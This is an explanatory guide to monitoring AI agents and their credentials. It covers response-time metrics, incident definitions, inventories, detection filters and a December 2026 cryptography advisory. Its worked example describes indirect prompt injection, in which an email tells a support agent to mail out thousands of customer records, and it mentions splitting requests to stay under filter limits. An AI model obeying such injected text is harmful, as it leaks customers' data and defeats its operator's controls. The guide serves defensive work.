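# Security threat monitoring and response times for AI systems and their identity and access controls

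## What is monitored and how response time is counted

Security monitoring of an AI system means continuously collecting and reviewing records about it so that its operator can notice and stop attacks. The practice grew out of ordinary cybersecurity and keeps most of its vocabulary. The new element is the AI agent, a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as sending mail or querying a database, and carries them out through tools. An attacker who can influence those choices may not need to break into a system.

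An organisation that runs agents has four things to monitor. The first is the models and agents. The second is the identity and access infrastructure, which establishes who or what is making a request and what it may do. The third is the screens through which people direct agents, because an attacker can exploit what those screens show or hide. The fourth is the governance processes by which staff install a new model version, widen a permission or switch off a filter.

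### One request, and one attack

A single request can involve all four. For example, a company that sells household goods might run a support agent that reads incoming mail, queries the customer database and issues refunds. In the morning, an employee opens the support console and tells the agent to work through the overnight mail. The agent reads a message from a customer whose kettle arrived broken. To find the order, it sends the database a query with a token. The token is a string from an identity system, and it lets its holder act with stated permissions until it expires or someone revokes it. It belongs to a non-human identity, meaning an account that software uses and no person logs into. The database checks the token and returns the order, and the agent calls the payment service to send the refund. If the refund had been above €100, the console would first have shown the employee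 an approval button. The €100 limit is a setting that one person proposed and another approved.

Now an attacker emails the same support address. The email contains an ordinary complaint, followed by instructions for the agent to look up five thousand customers and email their details to an outside address. This is prompt injection, which means placing text where a model will read it so that the model follows the attacker's instructions. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), classifies this as indirect prompt injection because the attacker manipulates outside data that the model consults.

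If the agent complies, every conventional check still passes, because the token and the permission to read customer records are both genuine. *When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with a chatbot that an attacker manipulates into revealing another user's data. The leak looks like any other successful call between programs on the network.

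The attack leaves traces in different places. The agent's log shows a complaint followed by a bulk query. The identity system's log shows a token reading thousands of records where it normally reads one. The change log may show that somebody recently gave the agent permission to send email outside the company, and a record of the console would show whether the employee had any chance to object. Meghnagi and colleagues recommend keeping at least prompts, outputs, tool calls, retrieval queries and the identity behind each interaction. This list covers the agent and its permissions but omits what the approval screen displayed and who changed a setting, both of which an investigator would want in the support-agent case.

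### The timeline of an incident

An incident is an event that has broken, or may well have broken, a system's security. Suppose the agent reads the attacker's email on Monday at 09:00. This is first access, and records start to leak within a minute. Detection comes on Wednesday at 09:00, when a monitoring rule raises an alert about outgoing mail. The alert sits in a queue until an analyst opens it at 15:00. By 16:00 the analyst has completed triage, which means judging the alert genuine, rating its urgency and declaring an incident. At 16:40 an administrator revokes the agent's tokens. This is containment, which stops the harm from spreading but does not remove its cause.

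On Friday at 10:00 the company tells the affected customers (disclosure). At 16:00 the same day engineers finish removing the weakness (remediation) by taking away the agent's ability to mail unknown addresses. The check that the repair holds (verification) ends a week later. It takes that long because an AI system can produce different outputs from the same input, so a single passed test is weak evidence that the repair works. Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* therefore recommends a watch period after each stage of repair.

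The order can vary. Here disclosure came before the repair, as legal deadlines often require. Detection also doesn't always come from a monitoring rule. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of production incidents in generative AI cloud services, which found that 38.3% of the incidents were reported by people, not automated monitors.

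Each common measure covers one stretch of this timeline.

| Measure | Starts at | Ends at | Support-agent case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection time | First access | Alert | 48 h |
| Time to acknowledge | Alert | Analyst opens it | 6 h |
| Time to triage | Alert | Declaration | 7 h |
| Time to contain, from declaration | Declaration | Tokens revoked | 40 min |
| Time to contain, from first access | First access | Tokens revoked | 55 h 40 min |
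| Time to remediate | Declaration | Weakness removed | 48 h |
| Time to verify | Weakness removed | End of watch period | 7 days |
| Time to disclose | Declaration | Customers informed | 42 h |

Organisations usually report averages over many incidents, under names such as mean time to detect (MTTD) and mean time to contain (MTTC). For *n* incidents,

MTTD = (1/*n*) × Σ (time of detection − time of first access).

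Companies can apply even this simple formula differently. One that counts an attack as detected only when a person opens the alert would record 54 hours here instead of 48.

Two other measures, dwell time and breakout time, come from conventional intrusions and fit this case poorly. Dwell time is how long an intruder is in a system before being detected, which for a conventional break-in equals detection time. In the support-agent case nobody logged in, so the 48 hours measure how long the theft went unnoticed, not how long an intruder was inside. Breakout time is how long an intruder takes after first gaining access to move to another machine or account. The support agent already has permissions on the mailbox, the database and the payment service, so the attacker doesn't need to move, and defenders can't count on that interval to react.

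### What a single "response time" hides

The time from first access to containment is a sum:

detection (48 h) + triage (7 h) + containment (40 min) = 55 h 40 min.

The company could truthfully report a response time of 40 minutes or of nearly 56 hours, but a manager couldn't tell from either figure alone what to fix. A second company would have the same total if its alert fired after five minutes and its analyst declared an incident ten minutes later, but the only administrator able to revoke tokens was away for the next 55 hours and 25 minutes. The first company needs better detection and a shorter queue, while the second needs another person with the authority to revoke tokens.

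When the count starts matters as much as the total time. Microsoft's success factors include being able to carry out at least one containment action within 60 minutes of declaring an incident, without waiting to learn the cause. The support company meets this target, but it would also meet it if an attacker had been exploiting the assistant for three weeks before anyone found out, as in a scenario that Meghnagi and colleagues pose. The target is a sensible test of whether a team has a containment step ready, but it doesn't measure how long customers were exposed.

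Research on agents uses the same words for still other intervals. *AIR* (2026), which builds incident handling into the agent's own working loop, divides the time this takes into check time (deciding that an incident has occurred), response time (running the containment and recovery actions) and eradication time (writing a new rule to prevent a repeat). It measures all three in seconds and warns against comparing them with dwell time or MTTC, which often run to days or months. *OpenSec* (2026), a test of models acting as incident responders, measures time to first containment. That clock stops at the first containment action even if it hits the wrong target, so the paper also compares wrong containments with correct ones. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, separates time to contain from "patch half-life", which measures how quickly repairs follow. To compare two products' response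 times, a buyer needs to know where each clock starts and stops.

The end of an incident is also unsettled. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the European Commission's reporting template calls for an end date without defining it. It could be the day someone fixed the system, the day the harm stopped, or the day someone remedied the harm.

### Vulnerabilities, threats, alerts and incidents

Some of the confusion about response times comes from mixing up four things that are timed separately. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) has definitions that help distinguish them. It is Special Publication 800-61 Revision 3 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

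A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit, whether or not anyone has. The support agent has had one since it became able to both read email from strangers and send email to strangers. The vulnerability clock starts when the company learns of the weakness and stops when the company fixes it, so it can run for months without any attack.

A threat is any circumstance or event with the potential to do harm through an information system. One example is criminals sending such emails to support desks. The useful interval runs from the day news of the technique reaches the company to the day it can detect or block the technique.

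An alert is a signal from a monitoring tool that something may be wrong. Alert-handling time runs from the alert until a person or program has judged it. Incident time starts at the attacker's first access, even if no alert fires. If an analyst takes two minutes to dismiss a real attack as a false alarm, the alert-handling time is two minutes, but the incident time keeps running.

### The NIST response cycle

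Nelson and colleagues also describe the incident response cycle that these clocks fit into. The previous revision, from 2012, used a loop of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. That suited a period when incidents were fairly rare and a separate team could usually handle one in a day or two. Incidents are now frequent, recovery often takes weeks or months, and teams may need to apply lessons before recovery ends. Revision 3 therefore replaces the loop with the six functions of NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework.

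Three of the functions are continuous and are not part of the response itself. *Govern* sets policy and responsibilities. CoSAI, which maps each function to AI systems, gives the example of deciding who may put new model weights into production. *Identify* means understanding the risks, which for AI includes keeping inventories of datasets, models and prompts. *Protect* covers safeguards, such as giving the support agent only the access its job needs.

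The response itself consists of *Detect*, *Respond* and *Recover*. Under Detect, staff analyse suspicious events and declare an incident when the events meet criteria the organisation wrote beforehand. Under Respond, they set priorities, investigate, contain and notify. Nelson and colleagues advise against handling incidents in order of arrival, and suggest weighing factors such as how critical the affected asset is, what happened to the data and how far the attack has progressed. Teams sometimes let an intruder continue in a closed-off environment so they can gather evidence, but Nelson and colleagues warn that the intruder may reach other systems during this delay. Recover means restoring service, checking the restored systems before they go back into use, and declaring the end of recovery against set criteria. The organisation uses lessons from every function to improve continuously.

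This cycle lists fixing the exploited vulnerability under Respond, as part of "eradication", and again under Recover. Two organisations can therefore follow the same guide and stop the remediation clock days apart, so each has to write down which event stops the clock.

Revision 3 also deliberately gives little procedural detail, because NIST concluded that the details change too often for a fixed document. For an assistant under prompt injection, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) gives a more concrete sequence: detecting the injection attempt or the odd series of tool calls, isolating the affected agent, revoking or replacing its credentials, patching the filters and policies, and preserving logs that cannot be altered undetected. NIST regards its guidance as unfinished, and its November 2026 bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists an update of SP 800-61 among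 the areas for future work, so Revision 3 remains the current text.

### What counts as an AI incident

NIST's criteria for declaring an incident rely on a definition of "incident", and there are several for AI. They differ on whether an incident requires an attacker and whether it requires actual harm.

*AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides for a NIST workshop, proposes two categories of incident. "AI under attack" covers events that actually or imminently endanger the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, of systems it enables or of the information they hold. "AI-induced" incidents are those where AI's use or malfunction causes harm in some other way. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) notes that the "under attack" category excludes cases where AI merely helps an attacker deceive people, for instance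 by writing better phishing emails.

The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, defines an AI incident in *Name it to tame it* as an event that causes actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment. It calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm an "AI hazard". The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also accepts near harm, according to Sidhu and colleagues. Brennen's *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026), a set of slides from the investment firm In-Q-Tel, includes potential harm and failures that involve no attacker. In a 2021 analysis of 169 publicly reported incidents, In-Q-Tel found that 95% were unintentional, though all of those incidents predate today's agents.

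In contrast, the newest definition, in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), limits a "control incident" to one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls. Near misses are a separate category. An attacker's injected text counts as an instruction, so the support-agent theft is a cybersecurity incident, not a control incident.

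Applied to the attacker's email, the definitions give different answers.

| Definition | A filter blocks the email | The records leave the company |
|---|---|---|
| Raunak and Cihon, "AI under attack" | Only if the danger was imminent | Incident |
| OECD | At most a hazard | Incident, if the leak violates customers' rights or does other listed harm |
| AI Incident Database | Arguably, as near harm | Incident |
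| Brennen | Probably not, since the agent never misbehaved | Incident |
| NIST, NSA and CISA, "control incident" | No | No |

Statutes use still other definitions of an incident. There is a practical case for recording near misses however they are classified. Sidhu and colleagues observe that mature high-risk industries build near-miss surveillance into detection, and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

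Blocked attacks can be recorded without being included in the average response time, and including them can lower that average sharply. Suppose the support company's filter blocks 99 malicious emails instantly but misses one, leading to the theft that took 55 hours and 40 minutes to contain. With the same defences, the mean time to contain is about 33 minutes if all 100 emails count as incidents, and 55 hours and 40 minutes if only the theft counts.

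## Listing the systems and learning of new attack methods

The analyst who opened the alert about the support agent had to find out what the agent could reach, which tokens it was using and who could revoke them. Staff can look these things up in seconds if the company keeps an inventory, a list with one entry for every AI system it runs. They also need it to judge whether a newly published attack method affects the company.

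### What an inventory entry contains

The support agent's entry might look like this.

| Field | Entry | Use in monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Hosted language model, release of 3 November | Shows whether a warning concerns this release |
| Tools | Read mail and attachments, query customer database, issue refunds, send mail to any address | Any other tool call is suspicious |
| Data | Mail from strangers, orders, names and addresses; normally one customer record per message | Gives a normal volume to compare against |
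| Credentials | Account "support-agent", one-hour database and payment tokens, yearly key for the model supplier | Shows what to revoke |
| Settings | Approval for refunds above €100; outside mail allowed since 20 November | Shows recent changes |
| Owner | Head of customer service | Decides which risks to accept |
| Suppliers | Model company, identity provider and console vendor, with a security contact at each | Shows whose advisories to follow |
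| Off switch | Identity administrator on call; deputy, head of IT operations; last drill 12 October | Shows whom to telephone |

The model version has to be exact. Suppliers often offer a general model name that points to their newest release, so an agent's behaviour can change without anyone at the company changing anything. The credentials field should give each credential's name and location, never the secret itself.

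The owner of a system is often not the person who can shut it off. The head of customer service can decide that the agent must stop but may not have permission to revoke its tokens. The deputy is there to prevent a 55-hour wait for an absent administrator.

Staff should also be able to search the inventory by the properties of each system, because a new prompt injection method usually applies to every agent that reads text from outsiders and can send data out, rather than to one named product. The support agent has matched that description since 20 November.

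Inventories go out of date because employees can connect a new agent in an afternoon. Staff can find missing entries by comparing the inventory with the identity system's list of non-human accounts, with model suppliers' bills and with network records of connections to those suppliers.

### Where news of attack methods comes from

A team needs several sources, because each leaves out something the support company would want to know.

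| Source | What it offers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| CVE | Public numbers for known software vulnerabilities, with affected products | Most prompt injection methods; mistakes in a customer's own set-up |
| KEV catalogue | CVE entries that attackers have exploited | Anything without a CVE number or a clear remedy |
| Supplier advisories | Details and repairs for one supplier's products | Weaknesses that arise when products are combined; quiet changes to hosted models |
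| MITRE ATLAS | A catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, with case studies | Which products a technique works on today |
| OWASP lists | Ten leading risks for language model applications, and ten for agents | Specific attacks; anything newer than the edition |
| Bug bounties | Flaws that outsiders report for payment | Methods outside the programme's rules; other companies' unpublished findings |
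| Red-team tests | Attacks on the company's own system by its staff or contractors | Methods the testers don't know; changes made after the test |
| AI incident databases | Harm that happened in practice | Incidents nobody made public; often the technical detail |

The first two rows are the foundation of conventional vulnerability management, and teams also use the KEV catalogue, kept by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, to help set repair deadlines. They are much less help with prompt injection, because a CVE number identifies a weakness in a particular product, ideally with the affected versions and a version that fixes it. An injection method may work on many models, some of the time, and there may be no version that fully stops it.

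A weakness may also go without a number because the supplier, which often assigns the numbers itself, regards the behaviour as a known limit of language models rather than a flaw in its product. If the model is hosted, the supplier can adjust it without customers installing anything, so it has less reason to publish a numbered notice. In the support agent's case, the weakness came from the company's decision to let the agent both read strangers' mail and send messages outside the company, not from a defect in any product.

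Some injection flaws get CVE numbers. In 2025 Microsoft assigned CVE-2025-32711 to a flaw in its 365 Copilot assistant that let an email make the assistant leak a user's data without the user clicking on anything. The flaw was in an identifiable product, and the supplier could repair it. A team that monitors only CVE will see cases like this but miss the general technique behind them.

MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP lists cover methods of attacking AI systems. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, gives each technique in ATLAS an identifier so that teams can tell when they are discussing the same one. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, ranks risks. Prompt injection ranks first in its 2025 list for language model applications, and agent goal hijacking ranks first in its initial list for agents.

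This kind of ranking depends on how its compilers weigh practitioners' votes against incident data. Practitioners can report a method before it has caused any public harm, but they may also vote for whatever their field is discussing that year. Incident data record actual harm, but they arrive late and leave out incidents that victims didn't disclose. A team should therefore check an edition's weighting before using its order to set priorities, though even then a risk ranked tenth can be the support company's largest.

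Specialists see the lack of shared information as a serious gap. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research, who ranked information and incident sharing second in importance, behind only a national deterrence strategy. They ranked a curated public hub of security tools and guidance first for cost-effectiveness. The rankings reflect the opinions of a small group, and some of the paper's authors work for companies that could profit from its recommendations, but those companies' disclosed interests lie mainly in testing, auditing and agent oversight, and less in sharing.

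### From a report to a decision

Suppose on a Tuesday a researcher publishes a way to hide instructions in PDF receipts, using text that people cannot see but a model can read. The support company logs the time the news arrived, which starts the threat clock, and takes the report through four steps.

1. **Does the method apply to us?** An analyst searches the inventory for agents that open attachments from outsiders and finds the support agent. If there were no match, the analyst would close the report with a one-line reason, so that a colleague could reopen it if an agent gained that ability.

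2. **Can we reproduce it?** Engineers try the method on a test copy of the agent with invented customer records. One attempt isn't enough, because the agent's outputs vary. If a method works with probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a method that works 2% of the time, 50 attempts would miss it 36% of the time, and 150 attempts about 5% of the time. An attacker can send thousands of emails, so a 2% success rate is still dangerous.

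3. **Would our monitoring have seen it?** The engineers repeat a successful attack with monitoring switched on and note which alert fires, and when. They also search stored logs for the same pattern, since attackers may have used the method before the researcher published it. If they find a match, they open an incident.

4. **Who decides, and by when?** The owner named in the inventory chooses whether to change the agent, add a detection rule, or accept the risk until a stated date. If the owner misses the deadline, the decision passes to a named superior.

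In this example, 6 of 150 attempts succeed, and only the outgoing-mail rule fires. That rule took 48 hours to catch the earlier theft. The head of customer service has until Friday noon and decides to switch off attachment reading until the engineers have a faster rule. The threat clock stops when the change takes effect.

The company doesn't have to finish one step before starting another. If the possible harm is serious, it can switch off attachment reading on Tuesday and test afterwards. It also shouldn't dismiss a method just because it couldn't reproduce it, since the researcher may have left out a detail that an attacker will work out.

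Most teams also review the whole inventory on a schedule, perhaps every quarter. Some events should trigger an immediate review of the affected entries:

- a new model version, tool, data source or permission
- a supplier's report of a break-in, or a change of supplier
- a published method that matches a property in the inventory
- an incident or near miss, including one at a similar company
- the departure of an owner or of anyone with an off switch
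- an official warning about a technology that many entries share

The first of these would have made somebody look again at the support agent on 20 November, when it became able to send email outside the company.

### The cryptography warning of December 2026

The procedure assumes that a report describes the attack method, but a warning that organisations received in December 2026 did not. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) called on the owners, operators and vendors of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. One reason NSA gave was that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. A joint statement the same day from NSA, CISA and ONCD, the White House cyber office, described the threat as not "immediate and widespread".

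On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that each had separately found weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms while testing unreleased models. They didn't name the algorithms or disclose their methods, but said that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, have always existed, and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Patching a software library therefore won't remove the weaknesses, and users must replace the affected algorithms, which they can do safely by moving to the NIST standards. Traffic recorded years ago may also be exposed.

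About four months earlier, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had reported attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a shortened version of the AES cipher. Because Anthropic named both, a company could complete the first intake step in minutes by confirming that it used neither. In December, a company could answer only "probably" at the first step and could not complete the second step.

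#### Listing where the company relies on cryptography

The NSA's first step is an inventory of cryptographic dependencies, and a company can make one without knowing which algorithm is weak. The algorithms are public-key methods, which let two computers agree on a secret over a connection that outsiders can read and let one party sign data so that others can check who signed it. The support company uses these methods in at least five places.

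| Where | What to record | What an attacker could do if the algorithm is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Connections to the model supplier, database and payment service | Key-exchange method and protocol version | Read recorded traffic |
| Tokens | Signing algorithm, and every algorithm the database accepts | Write tokens with any permission |
| Certificates, which tie a server's name to its key | Algorithm of the certificate and of the root that vouches for it | Impersonate the payment service |
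| Administrators' login keys | Key type | Log in as an administrator |
| Software and device updates | Signing algorithm, and whether the device can change it | Install malicious software |

Many identity systems sign each token with a private key, and the database checks the signature with the matching public key. Tokens need particular care because an attacker who could forge signatures wouldn't need to steal a token or trick the agent. Shortening the life of tokens, a common defence against theft, wouldn't help, because the forger sets the expiry date. Some tokens are random strings that the database looks up with the identity system. These have no signature to forge, but they still need a protected connection.

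#### Acting without knowing the algorithm

Outside experts tried to identify the algorithm from the wording of NSA's advisory, which asks operators to look in particular for algorithms outside NSA's approved suites. These include most elliptic curves, a widely used family of public-key methods. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, noted that they include the common 256-bit curves but not RSA, an older method, and concluded that those curves are probably broken or much weaker than people had believed. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, replied that NSA's earlier guidance already preferred the same alternatives, so the list would be the same with or without a new attack. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, added that NSA usually recommends one algorithm per family, and that leaving out the others doesn't mean they are insecure.

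*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that the security writer Bruce Schneier had heard from a source he considered reliable that one 256-bit curve, P-256, was "broken", though cryptographers use that word for attacks that may be far from practical. According to *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026), the chief executive of Cloudflare, a network company that had received a briefing, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves could be at risk. The 256-bit curves are the best guess at what is vulnerable, but companies shouldn't assume RSA will stay safe.

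Valsorda and Hurst disagree about the cause but agree on what to do next, so the support company can act without settling the question. It should secure its connections first, because an attacker can record traffic now and decrypt it later. Valsorda recommends a hybrid key exchange that combines an elliptic curve with ML-KEM, a post-quantum method. The company should start with traffic that will still be sensitive in several years, such as customers' addresses, rather than database tokens that expire within the hour. Anyone who decrypted recent traffic could use the yearly key for the model supplier for months, so the company should replace that key, but only once the new connection is running.

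Signatures take longer because the company depends on its identity provider and other suppliers. It can ask each supplier when it will support ML-DSA, the post-quantum signature standard. Where a supplier doesn't support it yet, Valsorda suggests RSA with 3,072-bit keys or the larger P-384 curve as a stopgap. Hurst points out that the company has to remove the old root certificate as well as add a new one. Any program that still trusts the old root would accept a certificate forged under it.

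The company can meanwhile watch for forged tokens. If the identity system records the serial number of every token it issues, a monitoring rule can compare that record with the tokens the database receives. If a token has a valid signature but no record of issue, either it was forged or the records are incomplete. No similar rule can detect when an attacker decrypts recorded traffic, because decrypting a copy leaves no trace on the company's systems.

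Migration timetables differ widely. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish theirs in the first half of 2027. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the US federal deadline was moved earlier in 2026 from 2035 to 2030. Hurst notes that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre kept its timetable, under which organisations with high-value data or critical systems finish their most important work by 1 January 2031. The centre still recommends a measured approach for most users. NIST (2026) wants organisations to accelerate sharply, starting with high-risk and critical systems.

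A retailer of household goods has less at stake than an AI laboratory or an army, and Soghoian warns that a rushed migration can itself take important systems offline. The company could reasonably decide to complete the cryptographic list before the end of December, switch on hybrid connections wherever suppliers already support them, and test every signature change on a copy of the system first. The head of IT signs the decision and sets a date for the next review. The company reviews the decision sooner if someone names the algorithm, a supplier changes its advice, or NIST publishes the faster timetable for retiring older algorithms that Soghoian says it has promised.

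## Detecting attacks on models and agents

The support company took 48 hours to discover that its customers' data had been stolen, although the agent's log contained evidence of the theft from the first minute. Nobody had set up a program to check the log while the agent worked.

### What to record

An investigator should be able to reconstruct a session (one run of the agent, from its first input to its last action), which requires five kinds of record.

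| Record | Support-agent case | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The complaint email, including hidden text and attachments | What the attacker sent |
| Retrieved documents | The text of every order and help page the agent read | Whether the instructions came from somewhere other than the email |
| Tool calls | Each query and the number of records it returned; each email and its recipient | What the agent did |
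| Outputs | The agent's replies and summaries | What information it gave out |
| Versions | Model release, system prompt, filter settings | Whether the same attack would work today |

The company should store retrieved text as the model received it, not just a link, because an attacker can edit a web page after the attack. A small change to the system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives the model, can alter how the agent treats email from strangers. If engineers don't know which version was running and can't reproduce the attack, they can't tell whether the weakness is gone or they are testing a different agent.

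Sidhu and colleagues add that operators should time-stamp every change to the model, its safety filters and its tools, and store logs in a form that exposes tampering. The support agent's account therefore shouldn't be able to edit or delete the agent's log. Sidhu and colleagues also want operators to record how many people an incident affects and for how long. For the support company, the list of records each query returned would show whose data had leaked.

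### Three layers of detection

According to Sidhu and colleagues, AI providers usually check these records at three speeds. Filters screen inputs and outputs while the model is running. Slower, more thorough classifiers then score how likely the flagged sessions are to be harmful. Other monitors check stored logs at intervals. The delays below are approximate and vary by system.

| Layer | Catches | Misses | Delay | Cost in privacy |
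|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate filter | Known attack wording; actions beyond a fixed limit | New wording; attacks in which each step looks normal | Up to a few seconds | Scans every message but need not store it |
| Slower review of flagged sessions | Attacks that show only across a whole session | Sessions that no filter flagged | Minutes to hours | Stores the full text of flagged sessions, which staff may read |
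| Periodic review of logs | Patterns across many sessions; past uses of a newly published method | Anything the company never recorded or has deleted | Days to months | Keeps records about everyone |

A simple immediate filter, such as a limit of ten customer records per incoming email, would have stopped the theft at the first query without needing to recognise the attacker's wording. But an attacker who guessed the limit could send five thousand emails that each asked for one record. Every session would stay under the limit, and a reviewer who opened one would see only a reply to an odd address. A weekly review of the logs would show that a single outside address had received details of five thousand customers.

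Filters that block also stop some genuine complaints by mistake. The company can block only clear violations, such as exceeding the record limit, and send doubtful sessions to the slower review.

The privacy risk grows the longer the company keeps its records. Replacing names with pseudonyms helps only partly. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from pseudonymised data. Deleting everything after 30 days protects customers better, but it leaves nothing to search if a researcher publishes the attack method in the third month. One compromise is to delete message text after a month and keep tool names, record counts and version numbers for a year. Those fields would still reveal a query for five thousand records, though not the wording that caused it. Microsoft advises organisations to settle this conflict between privacy defaults and investigators'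 needs before an incident.

Several layers of defense help less if one setting can disable them all. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes such a case. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop a model from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on traffic through Anthropic's human feedback platforms. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A flag intended only for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so the records a later review would have needed were missing. A daily test message that the filter should block, sent through every route into the model, would expose a gap like this within a day.

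### Signals that ordinary security logs lack

Microsoft recommends watching for unusual outputs, shifts in classifier confidence and surges in user reports. Standard security monitoring captures none of these well. It typically records the time of a request, the account, the program called and whether the call succeeded, so a call that leaks data appears as a success. A classifier's score stays inside the filter unless someone sets up logging for it, and user complaints usually go to customer service, whose system the security team may never check.

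The company needs a description of normal outputs to recognise unusual ones. The support agent's replies might normally be about 120 words long and contain one postal address. A reply with 40 addresses warrants an alert even if no filter flags its wording. The normal range changes with the seasons and with each new model version, so the company has to measure it again each time.

A shift in a classifier's confidence scores can reveal an attacker who is still experimenting. Suppose the injection filter scores each email from 0 to 1 and blocks those above 0.9. On most days, about 10 emails score between 0.6 and 0.9. If 200 do so one day, someone may be rewording an attack to find a version that gets through, and a log of only blocked emails would not show the increase. The cause could also be harmless, such as a new filter version that scores everything higher, so an analyst still has to read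 some of the emails to find out what changed.

Users notice and report many problems that automated monitors miss. If the company receives an average of four reports a day about strange replies, and the reports are independent of one another, 12 or more would arrive by chance on only about one day in three years, so 12 in a day is a sensible level for an alert. The company can count reports without storing any more customer data, but some customers will have seen the problem before the alert. Microsoft warns that a gap in a safety classifier can let through thousands of harmful outputs before a reviewer sees the first.

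Credential misuse leaves signals of its own in the identity system's logs.

### Why most alerts are false

Attacks are rare compared with ordinary use, and this limits what even an accurate filter can do. Take a large company that runs 1,000,000 agent sessions a day, of which 20 are attacks. Its filter detects 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary sessions. Each day it produces

- 20 × 0.95 = 19 real alerts
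- 999,980 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 false alerts

or about 1,019 alerts in total. In general, if *p* is the share of sessions that are attacks, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

share of alerts that are real = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Here, 19 of the 1,019 alerts (1.9%) are attacks, and the other 1,000 are ordinary sessions.

If each alert takes five minutes to review, the day's alerts take about 85 hours, more than ten people can work in an eight-hour day. A team of five would review 480 and leave 539 unread. After a week the backlog would be nearly 3,800, and a real alert could wait for days even though the filter raised it within a second. Analysts who see almost nothing but false alarms may also start to dismiss real ones.

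Detecting more attacks would barely reduce the share of alerts that are false. Raising the detection rate to 100% would add one real alert a day and leave the 1,000 false ones. For half the alerts to be real, the filter could wrongly flag no more than about one ordinary session in 53,000, compared with one in 1,000 now.

#### Adding a second filter

A company can instead run a slower, more thorough classifier on the 1,019 flagged sessions and send analysts only those that it also flags. This adds little compute because the slower classifier runs on only 0.1% of the traffic. Suppose the second classifier keeps 90% of the real attacks and 2% of the false alarms. The last column shows a worse case, in which it makes many of the same mistakes as the first and keeps 30% of the false alarms.

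| Per day | One filter | Second filter, 2% of false alarms kept | Second filter, 30% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alerts for analysts | 1,000 | 20 | 300 |
| Real alerts for analysts | 19 | 17.1 | 17.1 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 1.9% | 46% | 5.4% |
| Analysts' work | 85 h | 3.1 h | 26 h |
| Attacks missed | 1 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

In the better case, one analyst can do the work in a morning, and staff read about 20 innocent people's sessions a day instead of 1,000. However, 1.9 more attacks a day go undetected, or about 690 a year. Whether that is acceptable depends on how the company would otherwise handle the alerts. A team of five that can read only half of a single filter's alerts already misses more attacks than that.

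The two right-hand columns differ only in how far the second filter repeats the first one's errors. Two classifiers that read the same text and were trained on similar examples tend to make the same errors. A second filter that looks at different evidence, such as the tool calls instead of the email's wording, is more likely to give the better result.

The company can also have analysts read a random 50 of the roughly 980 alerts that the second filter discards each day. This would take about four more hours a day and find a missed attack roughly every ten days, which is enough to notice over several months if the filter is getting worse.

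The 95% detection rate is harder to check because engineers can't count attacks they never noticed. They can instead run simulated attacks and count how many the monitoring catches. If it catches 95 out of 100, the true rate for attacks of that kind plausibly lies between 89% and 98%.

Sidhu and colleagues recommend setting tolerances for false alarms and missed attacks in advance, and adjusting alert thresholds every month or quarter and after each major change to the system. They accept that operators will have to merge and suppress some alerts. If an attacker sends the same email 300 times, for example, analysts should get one alert with a count of 300. But they want the suppression rules to be open to audit and never to hide severe or new kinds of alert.

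### What frontier developers say they monitor

The companies that build the most capable models publish some information about their monitoring. In July 2026, Sidhu and colleagues compared the public safety and security frameworks of 11 of them: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. The totals below show how many developers describe each practice clearly, vaguely or not at all.

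| Practice | Clear | Vague | No mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment for reported flaws (bug bounties) | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Monitoring of users | 7 | 0 | 4 |
| Monitoring of outputs | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Channels for outside reports | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Attacks by the developer's own testers (red-teaming) | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| Escalation and whistle-blowing | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Tracing outputs after they leave the system | 2 | 0 | 9 |

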